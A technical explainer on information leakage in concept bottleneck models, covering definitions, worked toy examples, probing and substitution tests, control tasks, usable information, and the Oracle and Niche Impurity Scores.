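# Detecting unintended information in an interpretable layer built into a neural network

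## The concept layer and the information it is not supposed to carry

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of named, human-understandable concepts from the input, then predicts the task label from those concept values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying birds from photographs. The design is attractive because a radiologist or birder can look at the predicted concepts, see what the final prediction is based on, and correct a wrong value before it reaches the last stage.

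This holds only if the number for "bone spur" carries only information about bone spurs, which the architecture does not guarantee. Leakage is information in the concept values beyond what the true concept labels carry. A model can predict nearly every concept correctly and still leak, so researchers have built separate tests for leakage. They train classifiers to extract other attributes from the layer, estimate how many bits it carries, or swap its values for readable ones and measure the change in the output.

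### From a photograph to a species

The bird task has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as a particular wing colour or beak shape, serve as the concepts. A prediction runs as follows:

1. The input x is the photograph.
2. The encoder g, an image network, maps x to 112 numbers.
3. Those numbers are the concept values ĉ = g(x), one per attribute. A high value in the "black wing" unit means that the model predicts a black wing.
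4. The head f, here a single linear layer, takes ĉ as its only input and scores each of the 200 species.
5. The highest score gives the predicted label ŷ.

Each training photograph comes with its true species y and true attribute labels c. Koh and colleagues cleaned the attribute labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wing". The true attribute labels therefore describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

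Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training the encoder learns to predict the true concept labels, and the head separately learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. The two meet only at test time, when the head receives predicted values in place of true ones. Sequential training uses the same encoder but fits the head on that encoder's outputs. Joint training fits both parts together by minimising

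L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

where L_Y is the penalty for a wrong task label, L_C the penalty for a wrong value of concept j, and λ the weight on the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels.

The training regime affects how surplus information could arise and whether the head could use it. An independently trained head is trained only on zeros and ones, so it cannot learn to use small differences in confidence. A sequentially trained head can learn to use any surplus in the encoder's outputs. In joint training, the task error also changes the encoder, which can add surplus information useful for the task to the concept values. On the bird dataset, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network.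 Its concept error was 3.1%, close to the 3.4% of the other two CBMs. Joint training therefore recovered most of the lost task accuracy with almost the same concept accuracy. Leakage would produce this result, but slightly better concepts and a better-adapted head could also explain some of the gain.

The form of the concept values also affects how much unintended information they can carry. Hard concepts are 0 or 1, soft concepts are probabilities between 0 and 1, and logit concepts are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function would turn into probabilities. The sequential and joint bird models pass logits to the head. A logit and its probability carry the same information, since each determines the other, although one may be easier for a simple head to use. Hardening keeps only which side of the threshold a value falls on, but many hard values together may still leak information, as *Promises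 and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) points out. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, which leaves far more room for extra content. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) describes leakage about the task as present in CEMs by design.

### Entropy, mutual information and AUC

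Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable y that takes each of its values with probability p(y), it is

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a choice among 200 equally likely species has 7.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(y | c) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once c is known.

The mutual information I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c) is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it registers any statistical dependence, however complicated. However, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that learned concept representations are typically continuous and high-dimensional, so researchers can only estimate the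 relevant quantities or use proxies.

One common proxy is the AUC, the area under a classifier's receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier's score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike mutual information, the AUC measures one particular score, so it is low when that score combines the information badly, even if the information is there.

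### When the concepts are enough

A concept set is complete if the input x adds no information about the task label y once the true concept values c are known, that is, if I(y; x | c) = 0. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the Markovian assumption and measure how nearly it holds with the ratio I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), which is 1 for a complete set and 0 when the concepts carry no information about the label. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses an earlier measure of completeness, the accuracy with which a small network reproduces a model's predictions from concept scores. Havasi and colleagues object that such an accuracy score does not imply that the concepts capture all the relevant information in the input.

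In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) instead write incompleteness as H(y | c) > 0. The two conditions agree when the input determines the label, but can differ when the label contains noise that no input could resolve. For example, if radiologists disagree on an x-ray's grade, H(y | c) stays above zero however good the concepts are.

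In a small experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested a CBM with an incomplete concept set. They generated three independent quantities and asked whether at least two of them were positive. The three signs form a complete concept set. A network given the true values of only two signs reached an AUC of 0.875, as the set-up implies. When the two known signs agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, the answer depends on the missing one. A random positive case and a random negative case are therefore indistinguishable only if the known signs disagree in both, which happens one time in four. AUC counts a tie as half, which gives 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. But a jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its two soft values must have carried almost all the information the head needed about the third sign.

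### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Researchers distinguish leakage by what the surplus is about. Task leakage means that the value of concept i carries more information about the task label than the true concept does:

I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y).

Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept labels don't distinguish them. But the encoder can make "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for every cat and slightly less probable for every dog. The head can then classify the animal by comparing the two probabilities, while a person looking at the layer sees two correctly predicted concepts.

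Inter-concept leakage means that the value of concept i carries more information about some other concept j than the true concept i does:

I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), for j ≠ i.

The right-hand side accounts for the overlap between real concepts. Black wings and black backs tend to occur on the same birds, so even an accurate value for the wing gives some information about the back, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) benchmarks concept models using a variant that compares the information two predicted concepts share with the information their true values share.

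Both inequalities compare totals, so they can miss a real surplus. A unit that predicts its own concept badly loses some of the legitimate information counted on the right-hand side, and that loss can offset the surplus. The inequalities also don't cover everything in the broad definition. For example, a concept value might carry information about the background of the photograph, which is neither the task label nor a named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage can be useful when the concept set is incomplete.

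### A unit that is always right and still leaks

In a toy case, each input contains a concept c and a hidden bit h. The two are independent fair coin flips, so the four possible inputs are equally likely. The task label is y = h. The model's only concept unit is for c, and h is not a named concept, but the unit's output also varies slightly with h.

| True concept c | Hidden bit h | Task label y | Unit's output ĉ | Output thresholded at 0.5 |
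|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thresholding at 0.5 returns the true concept every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept carries no information about the label (I(c; y) = 0), so a head that received only c would be right half the time. But the outputs 0.8 and 0.2 occur only when h = 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 only when h = 0. A head that predicts 1 whenever the output lies between 0.15 and 0.85 gets every label right. Therefore I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit, all of which is task leakage. If h were a named concept with its own unit, the same bit would also count as inter-concept leakage in the unit for c.

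Concept accuracy cannot detect this leak, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the output falls, and h affects only how far from 0.5 it falls. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, is a finer measure of concept quality but does little better. It is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. It averages 0.164 for the leaking unit and 0.163 for a unit that always outputs 0.85 for c = 1 and 0.15 for c = 0, which leaks nothing. AUC, which depends only on how the outputs are ranked, doesn't reveal the leak either. The raw output has an AUC of 1 for c, and its AUC for h is exactly 0.5 because the two h = 1 outputs lie between the two h = 0 outputs. Someone who checked only the AUC for h would report that the unit doesn't leak, even though its output completely determines h.

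Joint training favors such a unit because leakage can lower the total loss. Without leakage, the head can only guess y, so the task penalty is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), while the concept penalty could fall to zero. With leakage, the task penalty can approach zero, and the concept penalty is 0.164 times λ. Leakage therefore gives a lower total for any λ below about 4.2. A higher λ does not remove this advantage, because the unit can encode h in a smaller difference. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.8, with matching values for c = 0, reduce the concept penalty to about 0.015 times λ. Havasi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, as a slight loss of concept likelihood for a large gain in label likelihood. Sequential training does not reward the encoder for leakage, but leakage can still arise by accident. If h made the concept harder to see, as shade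 does in a photograph, the encoder would naturally be less confident when h = 1.

Trained models show the pattern too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used the knee x-ray task, which has ten concepts, and trained models with only one concept at a time. It compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the true-value predictors had root mean square errors from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. All ten jointly trained CBMs did better, with errors between 0.44 and 0.50, which would be very unlikely if each concept value carried only information about its concept. The sequentially trained CBMs had errors much closer to those of the true-value predictors.

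The comparison works because a single concept predicts the grade so poorly. With all ten concepts, the true-value predictor's error fell to 0.16, well below the joint model's 0.42. The ten-concept joint model may still have leaked information, since inaccuracies in its predicted concepts could have raised its error by more than any leaked information lowered it.

### Present in the layer, used by the head

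Suppose someone attaches an independently trained head to the leaking unit. This head learned from true concept labels, and c carries no information about y, so the head gives both labels equal probability whatever the unit outputs. The hidden bit h is still in the layer, but the head does not use it. A probe (a separate classifier trained to predict some attribute from the layer's values) would still detect h.

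The clearest experiment on this difference is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The researchers first trained linear probes to extract grammatical properties from BERT's internal representation. To remove each property, they found the directions along which a linear classifier could predict it, projected them out, and repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

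Probes detected two of the properties about equally well, but removing them had very different effects on word prediction. A probe identified broad parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing them cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. For the beginnings of phrases, the probe reached 85%, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removal left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not track importance to the task, though six is a small sample and the method removes only what linear classifiers can find. The result for phrases also depended on the setting. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so a finding that a property is unused applies only to the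 model and task tested.

The inference is also stronger in one direction than the other, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out. A model that keeps its accuracy after the property is removed did not need the property, but a drop in accuracy does not prove that it did, because the removal may have damaged something else the model relied on.

A CBM offers a direct way to separate the two questions because its head is a distinct part that a tester can freeze (leave unchanged) or replace with a retrained one. In a substitution test, the tester changes the layer's values and measures the effect on the output. The test shows what the existing head relies on if that head is frozen, or what information the new values still contain if the head is retrained on them.

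A frozen head and a retrained head can give opposite answers about whether the layer still carries the hidden bit. If the unit's four outputs are squeezed from 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, no information is lost, since the four values remain distinct. But they all now fall between 0.15 and 0.85, where the frozen head predicts 1, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A retrained head returns to 100%. If the original outputs are instead hardened to 1 and 0, the frozen head predicts 0 for everything and again drops to 50%. A retrained head can do no better, because the layer no longer carries the hidden bit. The frozen head scores 50% in both cases, so retraining is needed to distinguish an unfamiliar format from lost information.

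## Probing the layer for attributes outside the named concepts

If a classifier can predict an attribute from the layer's values, the layer carries information about that attribute. Whether the information is surplus depends on what the true concept labels already reveal, so the test takes two probes. On the bird model it runs as follows:

1. The tester picks an attribute that the layer should not carry, such as water in the background, and labels it on photographs that played no part in training the model.
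2. The frozen encoder turns each photograph into its 112 concept values ĉ, which the tester stores next to the true concept labels c.
3. On part of this data, the tester trains a layer probe to predict the attribute a from ĉ.
4. On the same part, the tester trains a true-label probe of the same type to predict a from c.
5. The tester scores both probes on the rest of the data. If the layer probe does better, that is evidence of leakage.

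The true-label probe is necessary because the concepts can predict the attribute legitimately. A bird with a hooked beak and grey-and-white plumage is often a gull, and gulls are often near water, so even perfectly accurate concepts would predict the background better than chance. If the layer probe reaches 80% accuracy, that suggests leakage if the true-label probe reaches 60%, but not if it also reaches 80%.

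Subtracting one score from the other can still hide a surplus if the layer predicts its own concepts badly. Suppose the attribute takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability. The true concept separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, which gives 1 bit of information about the attribute. The unit for that concept has mistakenly learned to separate odd values from even ones, which also gives 1 bit. The difference is zero, although the unit and the true concept together identify the attribute exactly.

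Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the baseline to both probes. Applied to a concept layer, one probe receives c alone and the other receives c and ĉ together. The estimated surplus is

Î(a; ĉ | c) = Ĥ(a | c) − Ĥ(a | c, ĉ),

where each Ĥ is the average of log₂(1/p) on held-out data, and p is the probability that the probe gives to the attribute's true value. In the example this comes to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Hewitt and colleagues developed the method for language models, where the baseline was a fixed vector for each word. In the upper layer of one such model, ELMo, plain subtraction found 0.16 bits about part of speech beyond the baseline, and the joint version found 0.20.

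### A concept left out on purpose

The two-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues is a good test case because the experimenters knew which information was missing. The model had units for the signs of x and y but none for the third quantity, z, yet it solved its task almost perfectly. If the two units supplied the missing information, it should be possible to predict the sign of z from them.

Mahinpei and colleagues drew x, y and z from a normal distribution centred on zero. They gave the network seven features: w + sin w and w + cos w for each quantity w, and the sum of the three squares. They trained it on 2,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. Because the signs are independent, the true signs of x and y predict the sign of z with an AUC of 0.5, so no true-label probe is needed. When they used each unit's raw output as the score for the sign of z, the AUC was 0.75 for the x unit and 0.74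 for the y unit.

Those values are close to the highest that a raw output could reach, even though they look like a partial leak. When a random case with positive z is compared with a random case with negative z, x has the same sign in both half the time, and the x unit can then rank the two cases by z. The other half of the time, the signs of x differ, and a unit that ranks its own concept correctly must put the case with positive x on top, which is the right order for z only half the time. The ceiling is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Mistakes about the unit's own concept can raise this ceiling by at most 1 minus its AUC for that concept. The units scored 0.97 and 0.98 on their own concepts, so the ceilings were about 0.78 and 0.77. A trained probe that could treat high and low outputs separately would not have this limit.

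These figures are for a concept weight λ of 0.1. The task AUC also stayed above 0.98 at lower weights. At high weights, task accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network, which suggests that a strong concept penalty suppressed much of the leak. Adding a third, unlabeled unit to represent the missing sign did not remove the leak from the other two units, which still predicted the sign with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The new unit had an average AUC of 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 across runs. That average is hard to interpret because an output with an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, but with its predictions reversed.

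### Attributes the task does not need

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the joint form of the test to several kinds of concept model. They withheld some known attributes from the concept list, trained small neural networks to predict each attribute from c alone and from c together with the layer, and divided the estimated surplus by the attribute's total entropy. A value of 10% means the layer removes a tenth of the total uncertainty about the attribute, beyond what the true concepts remove.

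Two of their datasets, Shapes3D and MPI3D, consist of images that vary in a few known ways. The task in both is to name an object's shape. In Shapes3D, the withheld attributes are the floor and wall colours, which the experiment treats as related to the task, and the orientation, which it treats as unrelated. In MPI3D, they are the object's horizontal position (treated as related) and vertical position (treated as unrelated).

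| Uncertainty removed beyond the true concepts | MPI3D, related | MPI3D, unrelated | Shapes3D, related | Shapes3D, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 45.5% | 42.7% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 40.9% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 8.7% | 18.4% | 26.6% |
| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every model predicted the named concepts with 100% accuracy on both datasets, so concept accuracy did not reveal these differences. The CBM's layer removed a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D, although the task did not require that information. Almudévar and colleagues' minimal CBM adds a penalty whenever a unit's value departs from a fixed target for its concept, which leaves little room for other information. With the strongest penalty, its task accuracy on MPI3D was 24.9%,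 compared with 99.9% for the CBM, so the CBM's accuracy probably depended on information beyond the named concepts.

On the bird photographs, the CBM and the ordinary network both scored only 3.8%. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the layer is free of unintended information. The layer can remove only the uncertainty about an attribute that the true concepts leave, so if those concepts already predict the attribute well, the percentage is small even when the layer carries all the remaining information about it.

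### Gender and race

One hope for concept models is that a layer of objects and actions will hide a person's gender or race from the head, which makes these sensitive attributes an obvious target for probes. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested this for gender. They used 20,792 ImSitu photographs of 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling. Men appear in 51.9% of the photographs. The language model GPT-3 wrote the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the concept values. A sparse linear head then predicted the activity from those values.

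To find the concepts most associated with gender, Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of head, in effect a linear probe, to predict gender. The ten strongest concepts for men included "a necktie" and "a football", but also "clay" and "a mat". Those for women included "a blouse" and "a nurse", but also "a goal". A necktie is a visible clue to gender, so its weight can be explained without leakage. The weight on "clay" could come from leakage, or from the dataset showing more men than women handling clay. A true-label probe would help to tell these apart, but it couldn't be trained because nobody had labelled the concepts. The researchers used the gender probe only to rank concepts and did not report its accuracy.

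Their main measure, bias amplification, is computed from the model's output instead of the layer. It is how much better a classifier can guess gender from the predicted activities than from the true activities, after random errors are added to the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. Bias amplification was 8.19% for the concept model and 8.68% for a network trained directly on CLIP's image representation, so the concept layer barely reduced the gender information in the predictions.

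The next step gives better evidence that the information was spread through the layer. Tong and colleagues removed the concepts most associated with gender and retrained the head, but bias did not decrease. When they kept the original head and set those concepts to zero at test time, bias amplification fell by 0.5 percentage points for 50 concepts chosen by the gender probe and by 0.3 for 46 chosen by a language model. They suggest that the retrained head found gender in the remaining concepts. Legitimate correlations could produce the same pattern, since many objects and places are somewhat associated with gender.

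*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) is a useful example of how to set up a probe for race, although it tests a language model's representations of clinical text, not a concept layer. It balances five recorded race categories so that guessing is right 20% of the time. It also adds a nonlinear probe to the usual linear one, because a stronger probe may find information that a simple one misses.

### How a probe can miss a leak

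A probe needs labels, so it can find only attributes that someone has labeled. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Few people checking a unit called "young" would collect labels for basketball teams. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes they withheld would be unobserved in real use, and suggest using general scores computed from the named concepts instead.

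Even with the right labels, a probe may be too simple to detect how the layer encodes an attribute. In the running example, the unit outputs 0.9 or 0.1 when the hidden bit h is 0, and 0.8 or 0.2 when h is 1. Logistic regression fits a probability that can only rise or only fall with the output. Since the outputs average 0.5 for both values of h, the best fit is a flat line, and the probe is right half the time. A probe with two thresholds can learn the same rule as the head, and it is then always right.

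| Probe on the unit's output | Accuracy for h | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 0 bits |
| One threshold | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Two thresholds | 100% | 1 bit |

The true-label probe scores 50% here, so a tester who used only logistic regression would see two equal scores and report no leakage. Adding the squared distance of the output from 0.5 as an input to the logistic regression would raise the probe's score to 100%.

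Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, built a much denser code by hand. They generated five correlated binary concepts and represented each with one unit, whose value was between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was true and between 0 and 0.05 if it was false. In the clean version, the value was random within its range. In the leaking version, they divided each range into 16 slices and chose the slice according to the state of the other four concepts. Any single unit then determines all five concepts, but rounding it still gives the correct answer for its own concept.

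Standard scores for whether units carry separate information hardly changed. One fell from 99.99% to 99.50%, and another stayed at 99.93%. A score built from nonlinear probes rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, a clear detection, but it would have reached about 75% if every probe had fully decoded the slices. (The true label of one concept predicts another at an AUC of about 0.58, so a probe could raise the AUC by at most 0.42.) Nonlinear probes can therefore also miss much of a code whose steps are only 0.003 wide.

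Work on removing sensitive attributes from language representations has run into the same problem. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary, a second network that tried to predict the writer's demographic group from the internal representation. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representation did substantially better. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, similarly point out that a nonlinear probe can readily recover an attribute after a method has removed everything a linear classifier can use. A failed probe therefore shows only that probes of that type, trained in that way, cannot recover the attribute.

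The recorded inputs can also lack the attribute that the layer encodes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CBM on images of simple shapes in which the background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On the original images, which lacked these colours, the model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the class poorly, even though the concepts fully determine the class. The researchers conjecture that the concept values encoded background colour. Recordings from the original images alone could not be used to train a probe for colour, because those images lack the colour cue.

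Rare codes cause a milder version of this problem. If a unit reveals a balanced hidden bit on only 1% of inputs, a perfect probe's accuracy rises from 50% to just 50.5%. On 1,000 test examples, chance moves the accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, so the tester couldn't distinguish the leak from noise without examining those inputs separately.

### How a probe can report too much

A stronger probe is less likely to miss a code, but it can also find information that has no effect on the model's predictions. For example, the autoregressive CBM in the table above predicts concepts one after another and passes hard values to the head. The probe used its continuous values, which the head never received. On MPI3D, these values removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about the related attribute, almost exactly as much as the ordinary CBM's, but the model's task accuracy was only 24.2%, compared with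 99.9% for the ordinary CBM. A tester who wants to know what could affect the output should probe the values that enter the head.

Coarse concept labels can cause another false alarm. The bird labels describe species, so a young bird with brown wings may be labeled "black wing". If the encoder gives that bird a lower value for "black wing", a probe trained on the encoder's values can use the difference to tell young birds from adults, while a probe trained on the true labels cannot. This is leakage by the definition used here, but the encoder's value may just be a more accurate description of the photograph than the label is.

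A powerful probe can also learn the attribute largely by itself, so high accuracy can reflect the probe's training as much as the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure this, they proposed control tasks, in which the labels are random but consistent. In their main experiment, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

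| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one on real tags and far better at memorising random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on real tags almost unchanged and restored much of its selectivity. Penalising large weights and training on fewer examples also increased selectivity, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not do so consistently. The settings that make a probe selective also make it more likely to miss information encoded in a complicated way, so a tester looking for leakage should keep the strong probe and use the control task to interpret its score.

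Control tasks also have a weakness, because the representation may still help the probe learn random labels, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues. If the representation identifies each word clearly, the probe can memorise the tags more easily, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. The paper's own probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as a sign that the result is ambiguous rather than as evidence that the attribute is missing.

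A better control preserves any legitimate structure the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on language models. The probes predict whether copying an internal state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other link between state and label. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another.

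The same method would also work for a concept layer if positions were replaced with groups of inputs that share all their true concept labels. The tester shuffles the attribute within each group and trains the probe again. The true concept labels predict the shuffled attribute as well as they predict the real one, so a higher probe score on the real attribute suggests that the layer contains information beyond the concepts. This works only if the attribute varies within groups. For example, if each group contains only one species, the test can detect leakage about the background but not about an attribute that is the same for the whole species.

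### Information that a given kind of head can use

Mutual information takes no account of how hard a dependence is to exploit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difficulty with an encrypted message, which contains full information about its contents but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

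I_V(ĉ → a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a | ĉ).

Here H_V(a | ĉ) is the lowest average of log₂(1/p) that any predictor in V can achieve from the layer's values, and H_V(a) is the lowest it can achieve without them. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. The table's three values for the hidden bit are all correct because each is the usable information for a different family of predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear code carries much total information but little usable information.

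The choice of probe therefore depends on the head. The bird model's head is linear, so a linear probe gives a closer estimate of what that head could use, and a code that only a deep network can read is less of a concern. If the head has hidden layers, the probe should have them too. The probe should match a stronger head if someone may later replace the current one with it.

Larger families also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. On a small dataset, a flexible probe may overfit and do worse on held-out data than a simple one, even though the best predictor in its family is at least as good. A tester can guard against this by training several types of probe, choosing the best on a validation set and reporting its result on a separate test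 set.

Even a probe matched to the head measures only what information a head of that kind could use. The tester needs a substitution test to find out whether the existing head uses that information.

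## Measuring how much of one concept sits in another concept's unit

The named concepts are the easiest attributes to probe for, because their labels already exist. A tester can train small probes to predict each concept's true label from each concept unit, then check which units predict concepts they should not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned this idea into two scores, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) and the Niche Impurity Score (NIS). Both are still in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

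### The purity matrix and the Oracle Impurity Score

For a layer with k concepts, the purity matrix π(ĉ, c) is k × k. The entry in row i and column j is the AUC of a probe that predicts the true value of concept j from unit i alone. The diagonal entries measure how well each unit predicts its own concept, and the other entries measure how well it predicts the other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train the probes on 80% of the model's test data and compute the AUCs on the remaining 20%. Each probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The bird model has 112 concepts, so it would need 112² = 12,544 probes.

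A second matrix, π(c, c), comes from the same procedure with the true concept labels in place of the units. It is the baseline, with the same role as the true-label probe in the previous section. The score is

OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If two concepts are independent, each concept's true labels predict themselves with an AUC of 1 and the other concept's labels with an AUC of 0.5. If each unit also predicts its own concept with an AUC of 1 but predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.65, two entries differ from the baseline by 0.15. The norm of these differences is √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21, and since 2/k is 1, the OIS is also about 0.21.

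The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1, because no entry can normally differ from its baseline by more than 0.5. It also makes the OIS equal to twice the root mean square difference per entry. A score of 1 would require each unit to predict its own concept no better than chance and every other concept perfectly. Two units that each predict both concepts perfectly score only 0.71.

Squaring the differences removes their sign, so missing information raises the score just as surplus information does. If the two units predicted their own concepts with an AUC of only 0.85 and carried no information about each other's, the OIS would again be 0.21, although nothing leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the score as measuring undesired information that is "encoded, or lacking". The two cases can be told apart in the matrix, where a positive difference off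 the diagonal points to a leak and a negative difference on the diagonal means that a unit predicts its own concept badly.

The score can also miss a leak that affects only a few pairs. If one unit completely reveals one other, independent concept and the rest of the layer is clean, the OIS is 1/k, which is 0.009 for the bird model. Errors in estimating the AUCs easily outweigh that. The formula squares these errors, so they never cancel, and even a clean layer scores above zero. The clean version of the hand-built code in the previous section scored 0.047. A tester with many concepts should therefore look at the largest entries as well as the overall score.

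A more basic limit is that the matrix has no column for a concept that nobody named. In the three-sign experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with a unit for each sign, as well as the model with units for only two. The three-unit model's units predicted their own signs with AUCs above 0.999, but they also predicted the other two signs with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the signs are independent. This gives an OIS of about 0.25. The two-unit model's units predicted each other's signs with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66, which gives an OIS of about 0.22. Both OIS values are rough because Mahinpei and colleagues scored the raw outputs and did not train probes. The two-unit model gets a slightly better (lower) score even though its units also give the head almost all the information it needs about the third sign.

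### Information spread over several units

The OIS examines one unit at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of units reveals. For example, suppose the first unit's value shifts slightly up or down at random. The second unit's value shifts in the same direction when a third concept is true and in the opposite direction when it is false. Neither unit alone carries any information about the third concept, but together they determine it.

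The NIS tests for this as follows:

1. For each unit i and each true concept j, the tester computes the absolute correlation between them.
2. The tester picks a threshold β between 0 and 1. The units whose correlation with concept j exceeds β form that concept's niche.
3. The tester masks the niche, and a small neural network predicts concept j from the remaining units. Its AUC is the niche impurity NI_j(β).
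4. The tester averages this AUC over all k concepts.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for β = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and integrates over the thresholds:

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σ_j NI_j(β) dβ.

A value near 0.5 means units outside a concept's niche do not help predict the concept, while a value of 1 means they predict it perfectly. In the example, neither of the first two units correlates with the third concept, so both stay outside its niche, and the network can combine them.

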